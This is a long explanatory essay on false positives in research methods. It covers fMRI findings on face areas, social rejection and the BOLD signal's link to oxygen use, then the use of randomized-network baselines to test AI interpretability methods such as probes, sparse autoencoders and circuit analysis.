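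Doctors had a rough version of this map long before fMRI. Tatsuji Inouye, after the Russo-Japanese War, and Gordon Holmes, during the First World War, matched the blind patches in soldiers' vision to the paths of their head wounds. Both placed the centre of gaze at the very back of the brain and the edges of vision further forward, as fMRI studies later did.

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun reported that the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responded more to faces than to objects in 12 of the 15 people they scanned. They located the region separately in each person and then used separate scans to measure its response to new comparisons, such as faces against houses. Vul and colleagues later found that many studies of personality lacked this kind of independent test.

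Other methods confirmed that the region is involved in perceiving faces. Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find a similar patch in monkeys, lowered electrodes into it, and reported in 2006 that 97% of the visually responsive cells there responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through the face region of a man awaiting epilepsy surgery, who said that the doctor's face had turned into somebody else's. Researchers still argue about whether the region also serves other kinds of visual expertise, but hardly anyone doubts that it responds to faces.

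Language regions needed the same person-by-person approach because their position varies between brains. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have each person read sentences and lists of invented words, then define that person's language regions as the voxels that respond more to the sentences. Using this method, they found in 2012 that Broca's area contains two neighboring parts, one that responds to language and little else and another that responds to almost any difficult task. This helps explain why Broca's area looked so unselective in Poldrack's count, which pooled results from hundreds of papers within a cube at fixed coordinates and so included some of both parts.

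### Networks, surgery and decoding

In 1995 Bharat Biswal and colleagues noticed that activity in the left and right motor areas fluctuates together even when a person lies still. Later researchers found several such resting-state networks. In 2011 Thomas Yeo and colleagues used scans of 500 people to divide the cortex into seven networks, and got nearly the same division from another 500. Researchers still accept the broad networks but have dropped some claims based on them. In 2012 several teams showed that small head movements make neighbouring regions look more connected and distant ones less. Children move more than adults in the scanner, so part of the apparent maturing of brain networks with age was due to head movement.

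Hospitals use fMRI before brain surgery, chiefly to find out which half of the brain handles language. The older method, the Wada test, puts one hemisphere to sleep with a drug injected through an artery while the patient tries to speak. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues compared the two methods in 22 patients with epilepsy in 1996 and found a correlation of 0.96. This correlation is believable, unlike the equally high one for anxiety that Vul and colleagues found implausible. The researchers had not searched thousands of voxels for the best match, and patients with language on the right differ enormously from those with language on the left. In a later series of 229 patients, the two tests disagreed in 14%. The American Academy of Neurology's 2017 guideline accepts fMRI as an alternative to the Wada test for some patients.

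Surgeons trust fMRI less for deciding exactly where to cut. A region can be active during speech without being necessary for it, and a tumour can disturb nearby blood vessels so that working tissue shows no BOLD response. Many surgeons therefore still stimulate the exposed cortex while the patient is awake and talking.

Decoding, which infers from brain activity what a person saw or heard, survived where researchers tested it on data they had held back. Kendrick Kay and colleagues (2008) recorded two people's responses to 1,750 photographs and built a model of what each voxel responds to. They then showed 120 new photographs and used the model to identify which one the person was looking at. It was right 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, while guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. The model only had to choose from a known set, which is far easier than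 reading a thought, but the selection of voxels could not have inflated the score.

These successes rely on large effects measured many times in one person. Almost all were also checked against outside evidence, such as a brain wound, an electrode, a drug or a photograph not used to train the model. Resting-state networks have the weakest outside support because they involve no task whose outcome could prove the map wrong.

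### The claims that weakened

Reports of strong correlations between brain activity and personality fared worst. Scott Marek and colleagues (2022), using scans of about 50,000 people, found that typical links between brain measures and traits are so weak that detecting them reliably takes thousands of participants. Inferring a mental state from activity in one region also lost credibility, for the reasons Poldrack gave in 2006.

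*Does Rejection Hurt?* (2003), the rejection study that Vul and colleagues had criticised, tested whether social pain has a similar basis in the brain to physical pain. According to a Scientific American report at the time, students in a scanner watched a computerised game of catch, believing that unseen people controlled the other players. The players then began throwing to the student, but stopped without explanation after about 40 throws. The anterior cingulate cortex was more active during exclusion than during inclusion. Its activity rose with distress, while activity in a region of the right prefrontal cortex fell as distress rose, as if that region were damping the distress. Because earlier studies had linked the cingulate to physical pain, the researchers concluded, in words quoted by The Psychologist, that "social pain is analogous to physical pain".

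The conclusion is that exclusion activates the upper (dorsal) part of the anterior cingulate, that this activity tracks distress, and that activity there indicates pain.

The cingulate might have responded to surprise rather than to exclusion. *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion* (2024) describes the game's stages as coming in a fixed order of watching, playing and being left out, with the exclusion unexpected. In 2006, Leah Somerville, Todd Heatherton and William Kelley separated surprise from rejection by telling volunteers whether strangers had liked them, which sometimes matched the volunteers' expectations and sometimes did not. The dorsal part of the cingulate responded to violated expectations, and the lower, or ventral, part responded to whether the strangers had liked them.

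### Fifty-three games of catch

In *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021) pooled 53 studies of the ball game, with 1,817 participants, to test whether exclusion activated the dorsal cingulate at all. They placed a small three-dimensional bell curve at each published coordinate, using narrower curves for larger studies because those locate activity more precisely. They then added up the curves to find where the reported activity overlapped more than expected by chance.

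The studies converged on the ventral anterior cingulate, the posterior cingulate, parts of the frontal lobe, the posterior insula and the back of the visual cortex. They did not converge on the dorsal cingulate, even when Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng loosened the threshold. The 20 studies where people clearly reported more distress after being left out did not converge there either, so it is hard to argue that the game was too mild.

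Inconsistent labeling had hidden part of the problem. Fourteen studies reported activity in the dorsal cingulate, but in six the coordinates lay outside it on a standard atlas. Four other studies reported coordinates inside it but gave the region a different name. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng suspect that the 2003 result led later researchers to look for the dorsal cingulate. Some researchers tested it separately after a whole-brain search had found nothing there, or lowered the statistical threshold. Attempts to replicate the correlation between dorsal cingulate activity and distress gave inconsistent results.

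Earlier meta-analyses disagreed. One that looked only within the anterior cingulate found dorsal activity, while two that covered the whole brain did not. The anterior cingulate analysis also found less dorsal activity in the ball game than in other experiments on rejection, so the 2021 result can't be generalized to every kind of rejection. Pooling published coordinates can also miss near-threshold activity, as Lieberman and Cunningham had warned. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence that exclusion doesn't dependably activate the dorsal cingulate, but weaker evidence that the region never takes part.

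### Pain and rejection in the same voxels

Even if the dorsal cingulate responds to both pain and rejection, it could be doing different things in each, since one voxel contains a great many neurons. Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, using 60 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. In some trials the volunteers looked at a photograph of their former partner or of a friend, and in others they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. The photograph of the ex-partner and the painful heat increased unpleasant feelings equally.

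On ordinary contrast maps, pain and rejection overlapped in the dorsal cingulate and several other regions, which had been the main evidence for a shared system. The researchers then trained one classifier to recognise pain and another to recognise rejection from the pattern across voxels, and tested each on people it had not been trained on:

| Classifier | Painful heat or warmth? | Ex-partner or friend? |
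|---|---|---|
| Trained to recognise pain | 92% correct | 59% correct |
| Trained to recognise rejection | 59% correct | 80% correct |

Guessing would give 50%, and 59% is not significantly better. Each classifier worked on its own kind of distress and failed on the other.

The training helped produce this separation. Each classifier was trained to tell its own condition from all the others, which tended to make the pain classifier ignore anything that pain shares with rejection. But Woo and colleagues also compared the plain contrast maps, which involve no training, and found no significant correlation between pain and rejection within the dorsal cingulate or the other main pain regions. Some overlap remains possible, because the 95% interval around the 59% is 47–72%.

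Some of these researchers had argued for the shared system, and 40 of the 60 volunteers came from that earlier work. Discover's *Social Pain, Physical Pain* praised them for changing their minds. The team also included Tor Wager, who had joined Lieberman in defending the correlations that Vul and colleagues attacked.

Lieberman and Eisenberger still defended the idea in 2015, using Neurosynth, a database that links words in thousands of papers to reported activity, to argue that the dorsal cingulate is selective for pain. Wager and colleagues replied that the region also turns up in studies of many other things, such as conflict and attention. When Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng ran their own map through Neurosynth, it had only a small association with "pain". The best match was "social", with a correlation of just 0.18.

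Most specialists outside the original group now think the dorsal cingulate has many functions, and they associate the response to social exclusion with the ventral cingulate and the default network. Rejection is distressing and does change brain activity, but the claim that it uses the brain's circuits for physical pain has lost most of its imaging support.

### Scanning a few people for many hours

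People who argue over which region "lights up" assume that the rest of the brain is quiet. Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues tested this assumption in 2012 by scanning only three people, but having each repeat the same short task 100 times. The task was to watch a flickering checkerboard and tell letters from numbers. Averaging the 100 runs cut random noise to a tenth of its level in a single run, because such noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions.

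With so little noise, the signal followed the timing of the task in more than 95% of the brain. Many of the responses had unusual shapes, such as a brief burst at the start and end of the task, and the researchers found them only by allowing for responses that differed from the standard curve. The isolated spots on ordinary maps therefore resulted partly from noisy data and a rigid model. Taylor and colleagues use faded maps to try to show the same thing without a hundred scans.

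A person who starts a task becomes more alert, breathes differently and moves their eyes, and these changes also follow the task's timetable, so this result does not mean that 95% of the brain helps to tell letters from numbers. The result also makes statistical significance a less useful guide. If nearly every voxel passes the test once there are enough data, researchers have to ask how large each response is and what shape it takes.

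Other groups have since scanned a few people for many hours, an approach called dense sampling. The Midnight Scan Club, named after the cheap late-night slots its members used, collected five hours of resting data from each of ten people. In 2017, Evan Gordon and colleagues reported that these data showed features of individual networks that a group average blurs. That same year, Rodrigo Braga and Randy Buckner scanned four people 24 times each and found that the default network, which looks like one network in a group map, is at least two closely interwoven networks in each person.

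The best-known result so far concerns the motor cortex. Textbooks show it as a continuous map of the body from toes to tongue, based on Wilder Penfield's electrical stimulation of patients in the 1930s. In 2023 Gordon and colleagues reported that three patches interrupt this map, between the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. The patches connect strongly to one another and to regions involved in planning, and seem to coordinate the body as a whole. The researchers first saw them in a few densely sampled people, then in datasets covering thousands.

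Dense sampling suits questions about how a brain is organised. It doesn't replace the very large studies, because ten people are too few to show how that organisation varies with personality or illness. It does show that the usual design, with twenty or thirty people scanned for an hour each, was poorly suited to both purposes.

### Does the signal follow the brain's use of energy?

All of this assumes that a higher BOLD signal means more neural activity and a lower one means less. Koc and colleagues complicate this by noting that the signal follows a region's input and local processing more closely than the firing that carries messages elsewhere. In December 2025 Epp and colleagues raised a more basic complication. Because active neurons use oxygen, the researchers measured oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal and checked whether the two moved in the same direction.

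Their calculation uses Fick's principle:

oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × share of oxygen extracted

On average, in areas where the signal rose during arithmetic, blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by only 3.1%, consistent with the standard account.

But tissue can also meet a higher demand by extracting more oxygen from nearly the same blood flow. In an example Epp and colleagues give from an established model of the signal, oxygen use rises by 23% and flow by only about 5%, so the share of oxygen extracted has to rise by about 17% (1.23/1.05 = 1.17). This leaves more deoxygenated blood, and the signal falls by 1.3% even though the neurons are working harder.

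To see how often this happens, the team scanned 40 people while they did sums and an easy control task. It also scanned 30 of them while they recalled events from their own lives. Oxygen use moved the opposite way to the signal in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. Across both groups of voxels, the share was 40%, the figure reported in the headlines. It was also 40% in another ten people scanned with voxels of matching size.

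The most telling comparison involved voxels whose signal rose when people recalled memories (by 0.32%) and fell when they did sums (by 0.29%). Oxygen use in those voxels rose during both tasks, by 3.5% with memories and 1.7% with sums. An ordinary fMRI study would have reported that the region became more active during one task and less active during the other.

### The reply

Oxygen use is much harder to measure than the BOLD signal, and Epp and colleagues classified each voxel by the direction of its median change across people, without asking how certain that direction was. This matters because a noisy estimate of a small change often has the wrong sign. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is:

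P(wrong sign) = Φ(−true change / standard error)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a point. When the true change is a quarter of the standard error, the chance is 40%. The neuroscientist Alexander Huth made the same point with a simulation in which the signal and oxygen use always moved together. With moderate noise, about 40% of voxels still appeared to disagree.

Goltermann and colleagues (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, went back to the original data, which Epp and colleagues had made public. They had complete data for 38 people. Comparing only the signs of the averages, they too found disagreement in about 35% of voxels. They then asked in which voxels oxygen use had changed significantly at all:

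| Voxels where the BOLD signal | Oxygen use moved the same way | Oxygen use moved the opposite way | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |
| Rose or fell | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

Where the data are sufficient to tell, oxygen use almost always rose when the signal rose. It usually also rose when the signal fell, although the standard interpretation predicts that it would fall.

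The reanalysis could not classify most voxels. One of eLife's reviewers objected that Goltermann and colleagues had treated the lack of a significant change in a voxel as evidence of no change, when 38 people may be too few to detect a real one. If the signal rose with truly no change in oxygen use, that would still be a problem for the standard account. Another reviewer pointed out that the reanalysis used different methods to choose voxels and calculate oxygen use, which may account for part of the gap. The 40% figure is not a sound estimate of how often fMRI is misleading, but nobody has a better one yet.

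A separate experiment supports the doubt about falling signals. *Task-evoked deactivations* (Blazey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, with positron emission tomography (PET) while recording the BOLD signal. The 22 volunteers, aged 65 to 78, rested, pressed a button whenever a checkerboard appeared, or completed words from their first three letters. The tasks lowered the BOLD signal in the default network, as tasks nearly always do, but glucose use there did not fall and typically rose. It appeared to fall in some places only when the researchers measured each region relative to the whole brain, where glucose use had risen. The group was small and elderly, and earlier studies with a different form of PET had found that glucose use in the posterior cingulate rose in some tasks and fell in others.

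Work on mice suggests another reason why blood flow doesn't always match neural activity. According to the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026), blood flow reflects the interplay of two groups of brain cells, one that becomes more active as the animal grows more alert and one that becomes less active. In The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice*, Agnès Landemard, one of the researchers, said that the blood signal "reflects more than just bulk firing rate".

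The corrections from the earlier debates don't solve this problem. A permutation test can establish that the signal in the posterior cingulate fell while people did sums, but not that the neurons there did less. The doubt affects some of the lasting findings more than others. Visual maps depend on when the signal rises, and rises have held up well as a sign of neural activity. A decoder needs only a pattern that repeats, whatever causes it. The doubt is greatest for claims that a task "switches off" a region and for claims that patients' brains respond differently from healthy ones. In patients, illness can alter the blood vessels as well as the neurons.

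The Technical University of Munich (2025), where part of Epp's team works, suggests that future maps could show oxygen consumption directly. In the 2025 experiment, measuring oxygen consumption required an injected contrast agent to measure blood volume and about six minutes of scanning per condition, compared with 30-second blocks for the BOLD signal.

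## Do interpretability methods also find structure where there is none?

Unlike fMRI researchers, who infer brain activity from blood oxygen, researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every number inside a network exactly, change any of them and rerun the network as often as they like. Even so, since 2018 several teams have shown that popular interpretability methods find convincing patterns in networks that have learned nothing.

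A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using values called weights that are adjusted during training, and passes on the results, called activations. A language model starts with text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called an embedding.

Researchers have several ways to interpret the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from them, such as whether a film review is favourable. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, often an image, that most affected the output. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites the activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. A circuit is a part of the network that produces a given behaviour. According to *Understanding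 AI from the Inside* (2026), features describe activations in isolation, while a circuit shows how components affect one another.

### The counterpart of the dead fish

A randomized network has the same design as a trained one, but its weights are random numbers. If a method explains the randomized network as convincingly as the trained one, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

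The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The salmon's scan held no information about the photographs, so its active patch was noise, but a random network does hold information about its input. Each layer scrambles the numbers it receives but mostly preserves the differences between inputs, so two reviews that share many words still produce similar activations. A probe can therefore learn to separate good reviews from bad ones by, in effect, detecting words such as "awful", and this also works on new reviews. The probe's accuracy is real and repeatable, but it does not show that the network has learned anything about sentiment.

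Julius Adebayo and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2018 with two tests of saliency maps, both described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). In the first, researchers replace the network's weights with random values. In the second, they retrain the network on shuffled labels, so a picture of a dog may be labeled "teapot". The map should change substantially in both cases. Two methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the first test. A saliency map can look right simply because it traces the outlines in the photograph, which don't depend on the weights.

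Researchers still use the first test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three layers of an image classifier and acknowledges published criticism of randomizing a network from the top down. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still be useless.

Early work on probes raised a second worry, that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, whatever the network has encoded. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears. No network could have encoded these labels in advance, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Researchers should trust a probe only if it does much better on the real task than on the control. A careful study needs both this check on the probe and a comparison with a randomised network, which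 shows what training contributed.

### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
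|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomized | All weights, keeping the mean and variance of each original weight table |
| Randomized except embeddings | All weights except those that convert tokens to numbers and back |
| Untrained | They used the saved model from before its training began |
| Control | They gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared |

For each version, they trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text and randomly sampled 100 features from each. Another language model was given passages that activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. Using only that description, the model then predicted whether the tokens marked in other passages activated the feature. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

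In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that such scores separated trained from random networks. The problem is therefore worst in large models, which people most want to understand.

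The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract concepts would, while most features in the randomized models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it scores high even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore blame the scoring and do not claim that autoencoders fail on trained models.

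The researchers suggest that the structure comes partly from language, in which any given concept appears rarely. Suppose a layer's input is Dz, where z lists the few active concepts and D gives each concept a direction. Multiplying by random weights W produces WDz, which mixes the same few concepts along new directions, and an autoencoder can still separate them. In small simulations, random networks even seemed to increase this kind of structure. The effect may be weaker outside language. In a chess study the researchers cite, autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

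*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder adds up one direction per active feature to rebuild the model's activations. The partly randomized autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on the clarity of their features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

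The autoencoders were less random than these figures suggest. The most successful version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the random directions were completely fixed, the share of variation that one design could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores in another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Only scores on the single-feature test held up when the directions were fixed, with both versions scoring 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance, as in the multiple comparisons problem in fMRI.

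Their artificial data provide stronger evidence. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, all equally common, and asked four autoencoder designs to recover them. Three designs rebuilt about 67% of the variation, normally a fairly good result, but one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth recovered nearly all. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the fourth design recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

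### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

The autoencoder studies show that a good score can accompany a poor explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's strictest standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

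They ran each circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

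The totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. But two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, so meeting the standard was not enough to determine how the network computes XOR.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These results do not establish how many explanations a large language model would allow, because nobody can enumerate its circuits.

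### An algorithm for a network that cannot do the task

The search for placements used causal abstraction, which many researchers consider the most rigorous test of an explanation. An algorithm passes if changing one of its steps always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

If a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm stores whether the giver was named first or second and outputs the other person. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on this sentence and on one where the first-named person gives. They copy the part of the activations that supposedly stores the giver's position from one run into the other. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now output the wrong person. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such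 swaps that have the predicted effect.

The stored fact may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map that transforms the activations to gather it in one place. They normally allow only linear maps, which are roughly rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, a map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof requires, among other things, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output.

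The proof assumes a network that performs the task, so it does not cover random networks. The researchers tested those experimentally on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm about givers and receivers reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, although only the two largest models could do the task even after training. An untrained model's activations still preserve the sentence, and a flexible enough map can compute the answer from them and make the network output it, so researchers can mistakenly attribute to the network an algorithm that the map performs.

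The same study found two ways to detect this. First, accuracy was low on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so the map had partly memorised the names. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this, much as splitting the runs of one group of volunteers cannot reveal that the group is unusual. Second, the researchers tested maps at different points in the largest model's training. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

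This favours linear maps in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the method, adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, though some linear features need more than one dimension. The restriction to linear maps is still an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues could not justify it formally. They also found cases where even a linear map scored higher on the task than the network itself did.

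### The Dead Salmons paper

In December 2025, several of the researchers behind the XOR study brought these results together in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), which they have since revised. For their own opening demonstration, they gave BERT, a widely studied language model, random weights and fed it 300 texts from film reviews on the website IMDb. Several principal components, the main directions along which the activations varied, correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on texts held out from its training.

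The correlations may partly result from testing many components without correcting for the number of tests, the same error as in the original salmon analysis. 300 texts can yield up to 299 components, and if a researcher tested them all, about 15 would pass a cutoff of 0.05 by chance. The probe avoids that error because it was tested on held-out texts, so its success more likely reflects information that passed through the random layers.

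To find out what training adds, Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works with almost any method:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make a copy of the network with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method again to the copy, including any training of probes, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with B different random copies.
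5. Calculate p = (1 + K) / (B + 1), where K is the number of copies that scored at least as high as the trained network.

Twenty copies can be enough for significance at 0.05, but only if none of them scores as high as the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of 21 similar networks, with a 1 in 21 chance (0.048) of having the top score. If even one copy does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

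Twenty copies are also too few for a researcher who tests many layers. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies. The researcher could use fewer copies by recording only the best layer of each, just as the fMRI permutation test records only the largest cluster.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random copies:

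| What the probe reads | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | Better in every layer | Not significantly better in any layer |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Better in every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | Better from the embeddings onward | Significantly better by the final layers |

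BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the first result. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a test can miss a real effect, as strict thresholds in fMRI do. The other layers may also contain grammatical information despite the second result. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise the word can usually identify its part of speech from that alone.

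For the third task, the researchers randomized only the layers after the embeddings. The embeddings of place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers preserved more of it. Because the embeddings were also trained, this comparison measures what the later layers add and gives little information about what the whole network has learned.

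A comparison with fully randomized networks can still give false positives, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after one. They also call such a comparison "a very low bar", and most of their paper is about the problems it leaves unsolved.

### When several explanations fit

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
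|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The data are too few or too noisy | Another sample of reviews would give a different answer |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | A linear probe looks for something the network stores non-linearly |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The 85 circuits for XOR |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The result answers a different question | A probe finds a property, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it |

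A researcher can reduce estimation error with more data, but non-identifiability remains however much data there is. The paper defines it by treating an explanation, e, as a set of predictions about the network:

L(e) = average over all questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

- q is a question about the network, such as what it will output if someone sets a certain neuron to zero.
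- D measures how far apart the two answers are.
- L(e) is the explanation's average error.

The problem is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest average error. This condition can fail in a small network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by switching off everything outside each one.

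| Proposed circuit | Predicts normal outputs? | Predicts the output when X is 0 and A is forced to 1? | Same, but with B forced to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three circuits fit perfectly if the researcher looks only at normal outputs. None of them fits by chance, so correcting for multiple comparisons cannot remove any of them. Reverse inference in fMRI had a similar weakness, since real activity in the amygdala was consistent with anxiety, anger and happiness.

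Forcing each neuron in turn rules out every circuit except the one that contains both. Further tests can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. In a large network, it is hard to know which tests to run, because one pathway may take over from another only in certain contexts. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot narrow the set report all of it and say which alternatives they tested against.

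They consider non-identifiability the common root of most failures in the field. The circuit and causal-abstraction results support this well, but the probing results fit less neatly. The probe on random BERT correctly detects that the activations carry sentiment, and people then draw the wrong conclusion from it. By the paper's own classification, this error is a mismatch between measurement and claim.

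*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses causal inference theory to argue similarly that evidence picks out a class of explanations, not a unique truth. It also notes that an automatic description of a feature shows only which texts activate the feature, not whether it has any causal role. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether two networks share an interpretation, rather than searching for one correct circuit. Its test networks have two to six layers and were trained to carry out known programs.

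### Objections to the diagnosis

In the revised paper, Méloux and colleagues respond to five other views. One is that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical theory. They reply that most of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are already statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. Another is that a network really does run one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can identify it. They do not dispute this, but anyone who wants to find that algorithm needs evidence that rules out the other candidates.

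Choosing the simplest explanation can lead to the wrong one. In the example with two neurons, A alone and B alone are equally simple, so preferring the simplest does not separate them. The right answer is the circuit with both neurons, but this rule excludes it because it is larger than either.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues propose treating explanations as descriptive statistics, with no causal claims. This works for summaries of a network's behaviour, but many researchers in the field want to say that a certain component carries out a certain step, which is a causal claim.

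The pragmatic view, which judges an explanation by its usefulness, is harder to answer. A company that wants to flag angry messages from customers needs a probe that works on new messages, whether the network learned about anger or just passed on the words. A randomized network then serves as a baseline. If the probe works equally well on it, a simple word count might do the same job at lower cost. The XOR study also takes this view seriously, noting that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues share much of this pragmatism, but warn that testing usefulness without a baseline can still produce false findings like the one in the dead salmon. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

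### Methods that can tell the difference

Some methods already do better on trained networks than on random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), from some of the same researchers as the study of random Pythia models, examines a layer's computation as well as its activations. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output feature changes when each input feature changes slightly. If the table is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, each output depends on only a few inputs, which makes the layer's computation easier to follow. The tables were always much sparser for trained networks than for random ones. An ordinary autoencoder also showed a difference, but the new method increased it.

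*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features directly in a language model's activations, without training an autoencoder. The scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1:

| Model | Trained | Random weights | Candidate features that passed 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

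The gap is large, but the comparison used only one random copy of each model. By the formula in the Dead Salmons paper, one copy cannot give a p-value below 0.5. The random models also scored well above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between embeddings that persist through the random layers.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of copies. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve equations from physics, whose outputs vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling the data points would destroy this smoothness, so every smooth concept easily passes a permutation test. The researchers instead compared each network with five untrained ones and with at least 15 others trained on different equations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two comparisons to test a claim about a direction in a model's activations. It uses shuffled labels to check whether the fitting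 procedure alone could produce the effect, and random directions with the same statistical spread to check whether any typical direction would.

Whether trained networks look different from random ones can also depend on the statistic. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) tested whether networks that make predictions from tables of data process several labels jointly. On a simple measure based on shuffling, four trained models fell within the range of 12 random copies in all eight settings. A second measure, adjusted for scale, separated trained models from random ones.

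Even a method that passes may only be detecting a pattern in the text that training made easier to read. *Position* (2026) calls separating learned computation from structure in the data an open problem, and suggests studying how networks change during training instead of only inspecting the trained network.

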